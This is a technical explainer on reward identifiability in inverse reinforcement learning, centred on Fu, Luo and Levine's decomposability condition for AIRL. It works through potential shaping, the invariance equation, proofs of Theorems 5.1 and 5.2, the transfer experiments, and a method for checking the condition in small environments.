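# The decomposability condition for recovering rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

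## Before 2017: why behaviour does not reveal a unique reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, saw two uses for IRL: training machines from demonstrations and working out what reward a natural system optimises. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a Google Maps model of route preferences fitted to 110 million trips.

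Many different rewards fit the same behaviour. This is a problem for predicting what an agent will do after its environment changes, though not for simply copying its behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars has hardly varied. Past data could not show how buyers would respond to a lower rate, so economists estimated the buyers' preferences and used them to compute the response. An error in those preferences that has no effect on predicted behaviour under the old tax can still make the prediction for the new one wrong.

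Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some environments behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Their result covers rewards that depend only on the current state, in deterministic environments that meet a "decomposability condition", which makes it possible to separate functions of the current state from functions of the next state. Without this condition, behaviour can leave more of the reward undetermined.

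### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s'|s,a) for reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first. In IRL the observer knows everything except r.

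Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B. Each room has a "stay" button, which always keeps the agent there, and a "move" button, which always sends it to the other room. The reward is 0 for each step in A and 1 for each step in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to go to B and stay there. Under this policy, V(B) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer can estimate the policy and transition probabilities from simple frequency counts, which converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The ambiguity discussed here remains even with unlimited data and no estimation error.

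### What an optimal policy leaves open

An optimal policy normally picks one action per state, so it shows the observer which action is best but not by how much. In the two rooms, "always head for B" is optimal for every state-only reward with r(B) ≥ r(A), whether r(B) is 1 or 1,000. The inequality also allows r(B) = r(A), which makes the reward constant. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so it is consistent with any policy the observer sees.

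In general, an optimal policy does not determine a unique reward. Ng and Russell showed that the state-only rewards consistent with an optimal policy are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and action. Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero reward solves those inequalities in every environment and for every policy, so no number of demonstrations can rule it out.

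Much of the later theory therefore assumes a slightly different agent, one that maximises discounted reward plus the entropy of its own action choices. Entropy, −Σ π log π, is largest when the agent picks all actions equally often, so the agent gives up some reward in order to stay random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, derives the solution. In each state the agent chooses the probabilities that maximise the average of Q plus the entropy, and the answer, with the entropy term given weight 1, is

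Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The first two lines together form the soft Bellman equation, and the third is the soft-optimal policy, which makes better actions more likely but gives every action positive probability. Kang also proves that the economists' model leads to the same three lines. In that model, the agent's choices look random only because the agent responds to private shocks that the observer cannot see. If those shocks follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models.

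From the action probabilities, the observer can work out how much better one action is than another. Taking logs in the third line shows that the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their Q values. In the two-room example, the buttons lead to the same two destinations from either room, so V(B) − V(A) equals the reward difference, 1, and the log-odds of heading for B are γ × 1 = 0.9. The agent heads for B about 71% of the time and for A about 29%. If the reward at B were 5 instead of 1, it would head for B about 99% of the time. Under a constant reward it would head for each room equally often, so a constant reward no longer fits the data.

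A noisy agent reveals more about its reward than a perfect one because it errs often when a mistake loses little reward and rarely when it loses a lot. An agent that erred at a fixed rate regardless of the loss would reveal nothing extra. The observer can also recover the scale of the reward, but only because we assume they know the weight on entropy, since doubling both the weight and the reward leaves the policy unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) caution that real human demonstrations seldom follow any such model exactly. Everything below makes the strong assumption that the policy is soft-optimal.

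### Potential shaping

Even a soft-optimal policy does not settle the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had already found a large family of changes that leave optimal behaviour alone. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward by

r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over a whole run the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it started, so its ranking of policies does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from positive linear rescaling, any other change can make the agent behave suboptimally in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the first half to soft-optimal policies, where shaping leaves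 every action probability exactly as it was. (Rescaling does not survive the extension, for the reason just given about entropy.)

Shaping sounds harmless, and in the original environment it is. Fu and colleagues explain how it goes wrong elsewhere. Suppose the learned reward is a table over states and actions, with the shaping term worked out for the old transitions. The table then has the old destination of each action baked into it. In the two rooms, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10:

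| Room | Button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward | Log of action probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 0 | −1.24 |
| A | move | B | 0 | 9 | −0.34 |
| B | stay | B | 1 | 0 | −0.34 |
| B | move | A | 1 | −9 | −1.24 |

Now let an electrician swap the wires, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it where it is.

With the true reward, the agent presses "stay" in A, arrives in B, and earns 1 per step from then on.

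With the shaped reward, it presses "move" in A, collects 9, finds itself still in A, and does the same thing for ever.

Both rewards fit the original behaviour perfectly, but after the change, optimising one leads to the worst possible outcome under the other. An observer who had seen only the original rooms would have no reason to prefer either.

Storing the reward over triples (s,a,s') does not fix this, because demonstrations constrain the reward only on transitions that can occur. Gleave and Toyer note that the shaping formula may fail on the rest. If it held for every conceivable triple, the reward would be safe in any environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any expected value under the new ones.

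### Any value function will do

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a soft-optimal policy in a fixed environment. Their Theorem 1 starts from an observed policy that gives every action positive probability. Choose any function v of the state, with no restriction. Then there is exactly one reward over states and actions that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function, and with entropy weight 1 it is

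r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')|s,a].

Substituting this reward into the first line of the soft Bellman equation, with v as the value function, cancels the expectation terms and leaves Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). Exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp v(s), because the probabilities sum to 1, and this is what the second line requires. The third line then gives π. The proof must also show that no other value function solves the equation for the same reward. Kang argues that each application of the soft Bellman equation shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions by at least the factor γ, so there cannot be two. Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by bounding the difference in the states where it is largest and smallest.

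So the policy contains no direct information about the value function. An agent may press a button because doing so gives an immediate reward or because it leads to a state with high value, and Q gives only the sum of the two.

Counting the unknowns confirms the size of the gap. A reward table has |S| × |A| entries, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The policy supplies |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves |S| free numbers, which are the values v(s). In the two-room example, the table has four entries and the policy supplies two independent numbers, so two remain free.

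The simplest choice, v = 0, gives a reward equal to the log of the policy, shown in the last column of the table above. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward as a convenient representative of the whole family. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make such a choice by treating the demonstrator as myopic. The log-policy reward is a poor choice for prediction, because after the wires are swapped, an agent with this reward keeps pressing the old buttons with the old probabilities and so heads for room A 71% of the time. Fu and colleagues found that the version of their algorithm with no restriction on the reward converges to exactly this function, and in some of their experiments it did little more than mimic the demonstrator.

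Any two rewards in this family differ by a potential-shaping term averaged over the next state. Skalse and colleagues, who define rewards over triples of state, action and next state, find one further freedom, which is to move reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. For an ordinary optimal policy they find a much larger class of rewards, because the equation has to hold only for the optimal actions and becomes an inequality for the others. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the shaping result beyond finite tables to general state and action spaces with a finite horizon, where the reward is again fixed only up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

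Behaviour in one environment leaves |S| numbers undetermined, so they have to come from another source. Economists often supply them by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, an approach Kang credits to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments and watch the agent in each. If the observer can choose any transitions, a logarithmic number of environments is enough to determine a state-only reward up to shift and scale, unless the reward is constant. The scale remains undetermined because they assume an ordinary optimal agent. Fu and colleagues used a single environment and restricted the reward instead.

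### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward depends only on the state, its table has just |S| entries, and with two or more actions the policy provides at least that many numbers. Counting alone then no longer rules out recovery, but it doesn't guarantee it either, because some of the policy's numbers may be redundant.

Adding the same number k to the reward in every state raises the value of every policy by k/(1 − γ), so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. An observer can therefore identify the reward up to a constant at best, which means that every reward in the allowed class that explains the behaviour equals the true one plus a single number. This is enough for most purposes, because the constant does not affect choices under any other transitions either, as long as the agent cannot influence when the task ends.

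When can the observer get this far? Let r(s) and r'(s) be two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy, and write V_r and V_r' for their value functions. The derivation follows Gleave and Toyer. By the third line of the solution, equal policies mean

Q_r'(s,a) − V_r'(s) = Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s) for every state and action.

Replace each Q using the first line:

r'(s) + γE[V_r'(s')|s,a] − V_r'(s) = r(s) + γE[V_r(s')|s,a] − V_r(s).

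Now let u(s) = V_r(s) − V_r'(s) and collect the terms:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[u(s')|s,a] − u(s) for every action a.

This is the invariance equation. Conversely, if a function u satisfies it, then V_r − u solves the soft Bellman equation for r'. Every Q value in state s drops by the same amount, u(s), so the action probabilities do not change.

Neither the left side nor u(s) depends on the action, so the remaining term cannot depend on it either. This means that in each state, the expected next value of u must be the same whatever the agent does. A constant u = c always meets this condition and gives r' − r = −(1 − γ)c, which is the harmless constant again. Cao and colleagues show that a non-constant u always produces a non-constant reward difference by comparing the states where u is highest and lowest.

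In the two-room example, "stay" leads from A to A and "move" leads from A to B, so the equation gives u(A) = u(B). Log-odds of 0.9 give V(B) − V(A) = 0.9/γ = 1. The difference in value equals the difference in reward in these rooms, so the observer can infer that B's reward is 1 higher than A's, but not the overall level of the rewards.

This no longer holds after a small change to the building. Suppose a corridor C joins the rooms, the agent chooses between A and B there, and both buttons in either room lead back to C. The choice in the corridor still forces u(A) = u(B), but u(C) can differ from them because the agent has no choice of where to go from A or B. If u(C) = 1 and u(A) = u(B) = 0, the invariance equation gives a second reward that is lower by 1 in the corridor and higher by 0.9 in both rooms. The agent behaves identically under the two rewards, so an observer cannot tell from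 its behaviour whether it likes the rooms or dislikes the corridor. The reward has the same restricted form in both buildings, so the difference must lie in the transitions. To know when the reward can be recovered, we therefore need to know which transitions force u to be constant.

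## 2017–2018: the decomposability condition and the proof of reward recovery

The transitions force u to be constant in the two-room building but not in the corridor building. Fu and colleagues found a general property, the decomposability condition, that distinguishes these two kinds of deterministic environment. They found it while designing adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an algorithm they presented at the ICLR conference in 2018. AIRL learns a reward and a value function together, and the decomposability condition makes the division between the two unique.

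### How AIRL learns from demonstrations

AIRL takes its training scheme from generative adversarial networks, which pair two models. One generates samples, and the other, the discriminator, classifies samples as generated or real. In AIRL a policy π generates behaviour in the environment, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the demonstrator instead. In its first version the discriminator has the form

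D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The algorithm can compute π(a|s), since π is its own policy, and inserts the number directly. Training adjusts only f.

This form comes from the optimal classifier for telling two sources apart. If the sources supply equally many items, and produce a particular item with probabilities p and q, the probability that it came from the first source is p/(p + q). Here q is π(a|s), and exp f stands in for p, the demonstrator's unknown probability of choosing the action.

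Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its behaviour.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these records from the demonstrations.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

Putting the formula for D into the third step gives a reward of f(s,a) − log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus entropy, as a soft-optimal agent with reward f would.

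In room A, the demonstrator presses "move" 71% of the time. Suppose f already equals the log of the demonstrator's probabilities, but the policy still presses both buttons equally often. The discriminator D assigns a probability of 0.71/(0.71 + 0.5) = 0.59 that a "move" came from the demonstrator, and the policy's reward for "move" is log(0.71/0.5) = 0.35. The reward for "stay" is −0.55, so training shifts the policy towards "move". Once the policy presses "move" 71% of the time, D is one half for both buttons and both rewards are zero.

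At this optimum the discriminator cannot do better than guess, so exp f must equal π in every state. The policy now matches the demonstrator's policy π_E, which gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the advantage, the value of taking an action minus the value of the state. Kang points out that economists obtain the same quantity directly from observed choice frequencies, so the adversarial game adds no information about the reward beyond what the action probabilities already contain.

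The argument also applies only if training reaches the optimum, and Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL has no general guarantee of doing so. They add that the discriminator's objective matches that of maximum causal entropy IRL, the standard method for soft-optimal demonstrators, only without discounting, although people routinely run AIRL with discounting.

AIRL is closely related to generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and GAN-GCL. GAIL, by Ho and Ermon, uses a discriminator with no special structure. At the optimum, this discriminator outputs one half everywhere and can't serve as a reward, so GAIL produces only a policy. GAN-GCL's discriminator has the same exponential form as AIRL's but classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator trained this way overfits easily and gives the policy a poor signal.

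### Why the advantage is a bad reward to carry over

The advantage is the same function as the log-policy reward, which led the agent to the wrong room after the electrician swapped the wires. It transfers badly because the value it assigns to each action depends on where that action used to lead.

Fu and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator the next state as a further input and restricted f to

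f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The function g is the candidate reward, and h is a potential. After training, the user trains a new policy on g in the new environment. The user discards h because it represents a value function, which depends on the transitions of the original environment.

The split form can equal the advantage when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. In that case Q(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s'), so the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which matches the split form with g = r and h = V. For the soft-optimal agent in the two rooms, V(A) is about 12.41 and V(B) about 13.41. These values exceed the earlier 9 and 10 because they include the entropy bonus. Moving from A to B gives f = 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, which is the log probability of pressing "move" in A.

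But other choices of g and h might produce the same f. If g may depend on the action, such choices always exist, because any function can then serve as h, just as any value function could be made to fit the policy. Restricting g to the current state removes this freedom in some environments but not all. In the corridor building, the second reward found earlier can replace g if h is 1 lower in the corridor. Every value of f stays the same, so the discriminator cannot distinguish the new pair from the old one.

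The restriction also has a practical drawback, because the learner needs to know the state that actually followed each action. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a later extension of the algorithm, describes this requirement as infeasible in many offline or partially observable domains that lack a faithful simulator. It uses the state-action form instead, which gives up the recovery guarantee described below.

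### Linked states

Fu and colleagues call two states "1-step linked" if some state can reach each of them with positive probability in one time step. If x is linked with y, and y with z, then x is also linked with z. The transitions meet the decomposability condition if every state is linked with every other state.

Gleave and Toyer make explicit that the actions leading from the common state to x and to y may differ. In a deterministic environment they must differ, since each action leads to only one state. A link therefore means that the agent can choose between x and y from some state, and how often it chooses each is evidence about their relative values.

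In the two-room building, an agent in A can reach both A and B in one step, so the rooms are linked and the condition holds. In the corridor building, A and B are linked because the agent can reach both from the corridor C. But no state leads in one step to both C and a room, so C is linked with neither room and the condition fails. The agent can still travel between any two of the three places, so ordinary connectedness does not guarantee the condition. It depends on which destinations the agent can reach in one step from the same state.

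Kang restates the condition as a property of a graph. The graph has a point for each state that has a predecessor, possibly itself, and two points are joined when their states share a predecessor. The graph must be connected and include every state. The second requirement, which follows from Fu and colleagues' definition whenever there are at least two states, rules out a starting state to which the agent can never return. The state-only reward for such a state adds the same amount to every run, whatever the agent does, so it cannot be inferred from behaviour.

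### The separation lemma

The name "decomposability" comes from a lemma about sums. Let a, b, c and d be any four functions of the state (here a is not an action), and suppose that

a(s) + b(s') = c(s) + d(s')

for every transition from s to s' that can occur. If the transitions meet the decomposability condition, then a and c differ only by a constant, and so do b and d. In other words, the sum determines its current-state part and its next-state part separately, apart from a single number that can move between them.

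To prove it, move the current-state terms to one side and write p(s) = a(s) − c(s) and q(s') = d(s') − b(s'). The assumption becomes

p(s) = q(s') for every possible transition.

Suppose s can reach both x and y in one step. Then q(x) = p(s) = q(y), so q takes the same value at any two 1-step linked states. The equality carries over along chains of these links to all linked states. The decomposability condition links every pair of states, so q equals a constant k everywhere. Every state has at least one successor, so p(s) = k everywhere too. Hence a(s) = c(s) + k and b(s) = d(s) − k.

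Fu and colleagues state the assumption "for all s, s'". Taken literally, the phrase includes pairs of states with no transition between them, and then the lemma needs no condition whatever. One could fix s' at any single state and let s vary. The right side of p(s) = q(s') would stay the same, so p would be constant in one line. But an observer never gets that much. Demonstrations constrain f only on transitions that occur, so the lemma is useful only in the weaker reading, and the chain of links in the proof makes sense only there. Gleave and Toyer accordingly restate it for transitions with positive probability. (The original proof also has a sign error when it rearranges the equation, which does not affect the result.)

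The same proof also shows what remains undetermined when the condition fails. The states fall into groups, with links within each group but none between groups, and q must be constant within a group but can differ between groups. In a deterministic environment, each group adds one free number to the reward, so the condition is necessary for recovery as well as sufficient. The two rooms form one group, so the only free number is the overall level. The corridor building has two groups, {A, B} and {C}, so it has one harmful ambiguity in addition to the harmless one in the overall level.

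### Theorem 5.1: recovering the reward

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" from the dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transitions considered. Theorem 5.1 applies to any IRL method that returns a state-only reward r'(s) that produces the demonstrator's policy. If the true reward r(s) also depends only on the state and the transitions meet the decomposability condition, then r' is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

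The proof starts from the invariance equation, with u again the difference between the two value functions:

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[u(s')|s,a] − u(s) for every action a.

As before, the expected next value of u must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all successors of s must have the same value of u. This step needs deterministic transitions. If each action has a single destination, the expectation is just the value of u there, and the equation becomes

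r'(s) − r(s) + u(s) = γu(s') for every possible transition.

This has the form p(s) = q(s'), so by the separation lemma γu is constant. Because γ > 0, u also equals some constant c. Substituting c back gives r'(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. The learned reward therefore equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled.

If transitions are random, the equation constrains only the average of u over the possible next states. Two actions can lead to different states and still give the same average. For example, an even chance of landing where u is 1 or −1 gives the same average as always landing where u is 0. A random environment can still satisfy the definition of linked states, which requires only that the transitions have positive probability, but the proof fails at this step.

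Fu and colleagues do not mention determinism in the statement of Theorem 5.1, although they assume it in their separate theorem about AIRL. Gleave and Toyer rewrote the proof to show where each assumption enters. They allow random transitions and rewards over triples (s,a,s') up to the equation between expectations, and assume determinism only to remove the expectations. Their version of the theorem has the word "deterministic" in bold, together with the requirement γ > 0. They call the decomposability condition "a strong requirement".

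### What AIRL recovers

The corresponding result for AIRL applies the lemma once more. Assume a state-only true reward, deterministic transitions that meet the condition, and training that has reached the optimum, so that f equals the advantage. Writing out both sides gives

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

on every possible transition. The current-state parts are g − h on the left and r − V on the right, and the next-state parts are γh and γV. By the lemma each pair differs by a constant. Hence h equals the value function plus a constant, and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

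Fu and colleagues leave the two constants unspecified. Kang shows that a single number c fixes both:

h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

For example, if h is 2 too high in both rooms, g is 0.2 too high in both. The learner cannot find c, but it does not need to.

Random transitions cause a second problem for AIRL, separate from the gap in Theorem 5.1. The advantage depends on the state and the action, while f in its split form depends on the state and the next state. Gleave and Toyer point out that two actions may both lead to the same s' with different probabilities and different advantages, yet f must assign both transitions the same number. In that case, no choice of g and h reaches the optimum that the proof assumes. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. One could instead replace h(s') with its expected value under a learned transition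 model, but Kang notes that this fixes only the mismatch in form, and the average of u can still hide differences between states.

The theorem also has no approximate version. Fu and colleagues mention that the definition of a disentangled reward could be extended to allow some suboptimality, but leave this to future work. The proof suggests that if f is off by at most ε on each transition, the error in h can differ by up to 2ε/γ between two states that share a predecessor, and these differences can add up along a chain of links. An environment that connects its states only through long chains therefore meets the condition but offers weak protection against errors from an imperfectly trained discriminator.

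### Theorem 5.2: why the reward must not depend on the action

Theorem 5.1 shows that, given the decomposability condition, restricting the learned reward to the state is enough to make it disentangled with respect to all dynamics. In Theorem 5.2, Fu and colleagues argue that the restriction is also necessary, meaning that any learned reward r'(s,a,s') that is disentangled in this way depends only on the state.

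Their proof is an example with three states. From the start S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, both with reward 0. The only action in A returns the agent to S with reward +1, and the only action in B returns it with reward −1. There is no discounting. The best policy goes to A and back for ever. Now move each reward one step earlier:

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
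| S | a | 0 | +1 |
| S | b | 0 | −1 |
| A | return | +1 | 0 |
| B | return | −1 | 0 |

This is potential shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1, so the best policy stays the same. If the destinations are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent with the shaped reward still chooses a, because its reward for a is still +1. It now visits B on every round trip and loses 1 of true reward each time.

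The example shows that one action-dependent reward fails, and a short argument extends this to all of them, as the theorem states. Suppose the actions in an environment have no effect on where the agent goes. If the true reward depends only on the state, a soft-optimal agent picks all actions equally often. Under a learned reward r'(s,a), the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their rewards. The two policies can agree only if this difference is zero, so r' cannot depend on the action.

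As worded, however, the theorem is too strong, because it also rules out any dependence on the next state. Gleave and Toyer's result on shaping implies that a reward of the form r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the next state that actually occurs, is disentangled even though it depends on s'. Theorem 5.2 holds for rewards over states and actions, which do not take the next state as an input.

Restricting the learner to state-only rewards does not always remove the ambiguity, either. In the three-state example, as in the corridor building, A and B are linked and S is linked with neither, so demonstrations still don't determine the reward. An environment that let the agent wait in S would reveal the difference between the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

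### The experiments

Fu and colleagues tested whether a reward learned in one environment still works in another. In each test, they trained an expert on a known reward and gave the learner the expert's demonstrations but not the reward. They then changed the environment and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

The smallest test used decision problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. The reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 in every other state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while the version with a state-action reward recovered a shaped advantage. Under a new transition matrix, the state-only reward led to optimal performance, but the state-action reward led to a policy only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

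This is the only one of the experiments that compares the learned reward with the true one state by state, so it is the most direct evidence of recovery. But the theorem for AIRL assumes that each action leads to a single next state, and a randomly drawn transition matrix normally spreads each action's probability over several. Counting equations suggests why recovery worked anyway. The four actions allow three independent comparisons in each of the 16 states, which gives 48 linear equations for the 16 values of u. A constant u always solves them, and with random coefficients there would almost never be another solution. Recovery would therefore be expected in such problems even without the reasoning about linked states.

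The other two tests used simulated physical control tasks. In the first, a point mass had to reach a goal in a small two-dimensional maze. During training a wall forced it to go around on the left, and in the test environment it had to go around on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs. The scores below are means over five runs, and higher is better.

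| What carried over to the new environment | Shifted maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy used directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Nothing (new policy trained on the true reward) | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL nearly matched training on the true reward. Agents from the other methods kept to the old path, which the wall now blocked. In the ant test, only state-only AIRL made the ant move forwards. The ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs, whereas the intact ant had run sideways. Fu and colleagues call their transfer results "near-optimal", which fits the maze much better than the ant test, where state-only AIRL scored only about two fifths of what the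 true reward achieved.

The comparison between the two versions of AIRL is good evidence that making the reward depend only on the state helps transfer. This restriction was not enough for GAN-GCL, whose state-only version did no better than its state-action version. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor learning even on the original task. The restriction can also lower performance when no transfer is involved. On Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811.2.

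The experiments provide much less evidence about the decomposability condition, because Fu and colleagues did not compare environments that meet it with environments that do not. Good transfer to one new environment also does not show that the reward was recovered, since a wrong reward can by chance produce the right behaviour there. In the two control tasks, AIRL used a linear function for g and a two-layer neural network for h. A linear g has far fewer free parameters than an arbitrary state-only reward, so it could rule out many false rewards even where the condition fails.

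Whether a method recovers the reward can also depend on training. Fu and colleagues report that IRL methods often learn a reward that explains behaviour only near the current policy and is hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. The theorem assumes an exact optimum, where this would be unnecessary.

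Later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the maze and disabled-ant transfers and added three more, including one to an ant with legs twice as long. They also varied the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the learned rewards transferred well, provided that a second algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trained the new policy. With SAC inside AIRL, the rewards transferred poorly, although SAC imitated the demonstrator better. Both cases used the same environments, so whether those environments satisfied the decomposability condition cannot explain the difference.

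Zhang and colleagues blame SAC's entropy bonus, which in their analysis leaves a term in the reward that depends on the old policy. That term appears because they assume that the expert maximises only reward, while the learner also maximises entropy. If both maximise entropy, as in Theorem 5.1, the term cancels. Their result therefore does not contradict the theorem, but it shows how much the theorem depends on modelling the demonstrator correctly.

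Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the decomposability condition, and that if the agent can already reach every state, adding an action that keeps it in place is one way to satisfy it. They do not derive that the condition holds for the maze or the ant.

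## 2018–2022: which environments meet the condition and why it is hard to check

Later papers adopted the decomposability condition from Fu and colleagues and, like them, asserted that it holds. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) adjusts a state-only reward until a soft-optimal agent visits each state about as often as the expert does. It cites Theorem 5.1 to argue that this reward matches the true one up to a constant. The paper calls the condition "mild" and says that any of its environments can satisfy it. It gives no calculation for any of these environments, which are five robots (an ant, a hopper, a half-cheetah, a walker and a reaching arm) in MuJoCo, a physics simulator used in many reinforcement learning benchmarks.

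*oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL to agents that switch between several sub-policies, each with its own learned reward. It assumes the condition to prove that each learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. The constants may differ between sub-policies, so an agent could favour one sub-policy only because its constant is larger, even where the condition holds.

Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as MuJoCo tasks or Atari games satisfy the decomposability condition, and they warn that many environments do not. Nobody seems to have published a check for either since, and Kang still assumes the condition in 2026. *Hybrid-AIRL*, whose benchmarks include the ant and the half-cheetah, restates the recovery result without any condition on the transitions and for a reward that may depend on the action.

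Good experimental scores can't replace checking the condition. In one test, Ni and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on the learned rewards and scored them by the true reward. A false reward that explains the expert's behaviour perfectly would pass this test too. *oIRL* did change the environment, for example by doubling the length of the ant's legs, but it carried over the learned policy instead of training a new one on the learned reward, so its transfer scores are weak evidence that it recovered the reward.

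### A check for small environments

When an environment has finitely many states and we know all its possible transitions, a short algorithm settles the matter:

1. Put every state in a group of its own.
2. For each state, list the states that the agent can reach from it in one step under any action, and merge their groups.
3. Count the groups that remain. The condition holds if there is exactly one.

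Checking the condition with union-find, a standard method for merging sets, takes time almost proportional to the number of possible transitions, so a gridworld with a million cells is easy to check. If the environment is deterministic and the condition fails, the number of groups left after merging equals the number of free values in the reward.

Suppose three states form a ring, where A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, and the agent can also stay in A. The successors of A are A and B, so the algorithm merges those two. B and C have only one successor each, so they cause no further merging. The result is two groups, {A, B} and {C}, and the condition fails even though the agent can get from any state to any other and can stay in A. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a self-transition at every state. This works because each state is then linked with all its successors, but a self-transition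 at only one state may not be enough. The remedy also requires new demonstrations, because the existing ones were produced without the added actions.

It is often quicker to show that the condition fails by finding a feature of the next state that depends only on the current state, whatever the agent does, and that differs between some states. All successors of a state then share the same value of the feature, so no chain of links can connect states with different values. Such a feature exists whenever the algorithm ends with more than one group, because the group a state belongs to is such a feature.

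### Cycles and checkerboards

Gleave and Toyer's simplest failure is a two-state cycle, in which every action leads from A to B or from B to A. The feature here is the next state itself. Take u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. The invariance equation gives

r'(A) − r(A) = γ × 0 − 1 = −1

r'(B) − r(B) = γ × 1 − 0 = γ.

Lowering the reward in A by 1 and raising it in B by γ therefore changes no behaviour. This is expected when the agent has no real choices, but it also happens in environments with many choices.

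Gleave and Toyer's other example is a gridworld coloured like a checkerboard, where each action moves the agent up, down, left or right. Every move takes the agent to a cell of the opposite colour. The agent can't control the colour of the next cell, so the algorithm ends with two groups, one per colour. With γ = 0.9, an observer can't detect a change that subtracts 1 from the reward of every white cell and adds 0.9 to the reward of every black one.

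The error changes the agent's best behavior once the agent can stay in place. Suppose the true reward is 1 at a white goal cell and 0 elsewhere, and the altered reward is 0 at the goal, −1 on the other white cells and 0.9 on the black ones. With a "stay" action, an agent with the true reward goes to the goal and stays there, while an agent with the altered reward does best by staying on a black cell and has no reason to go to the goal.

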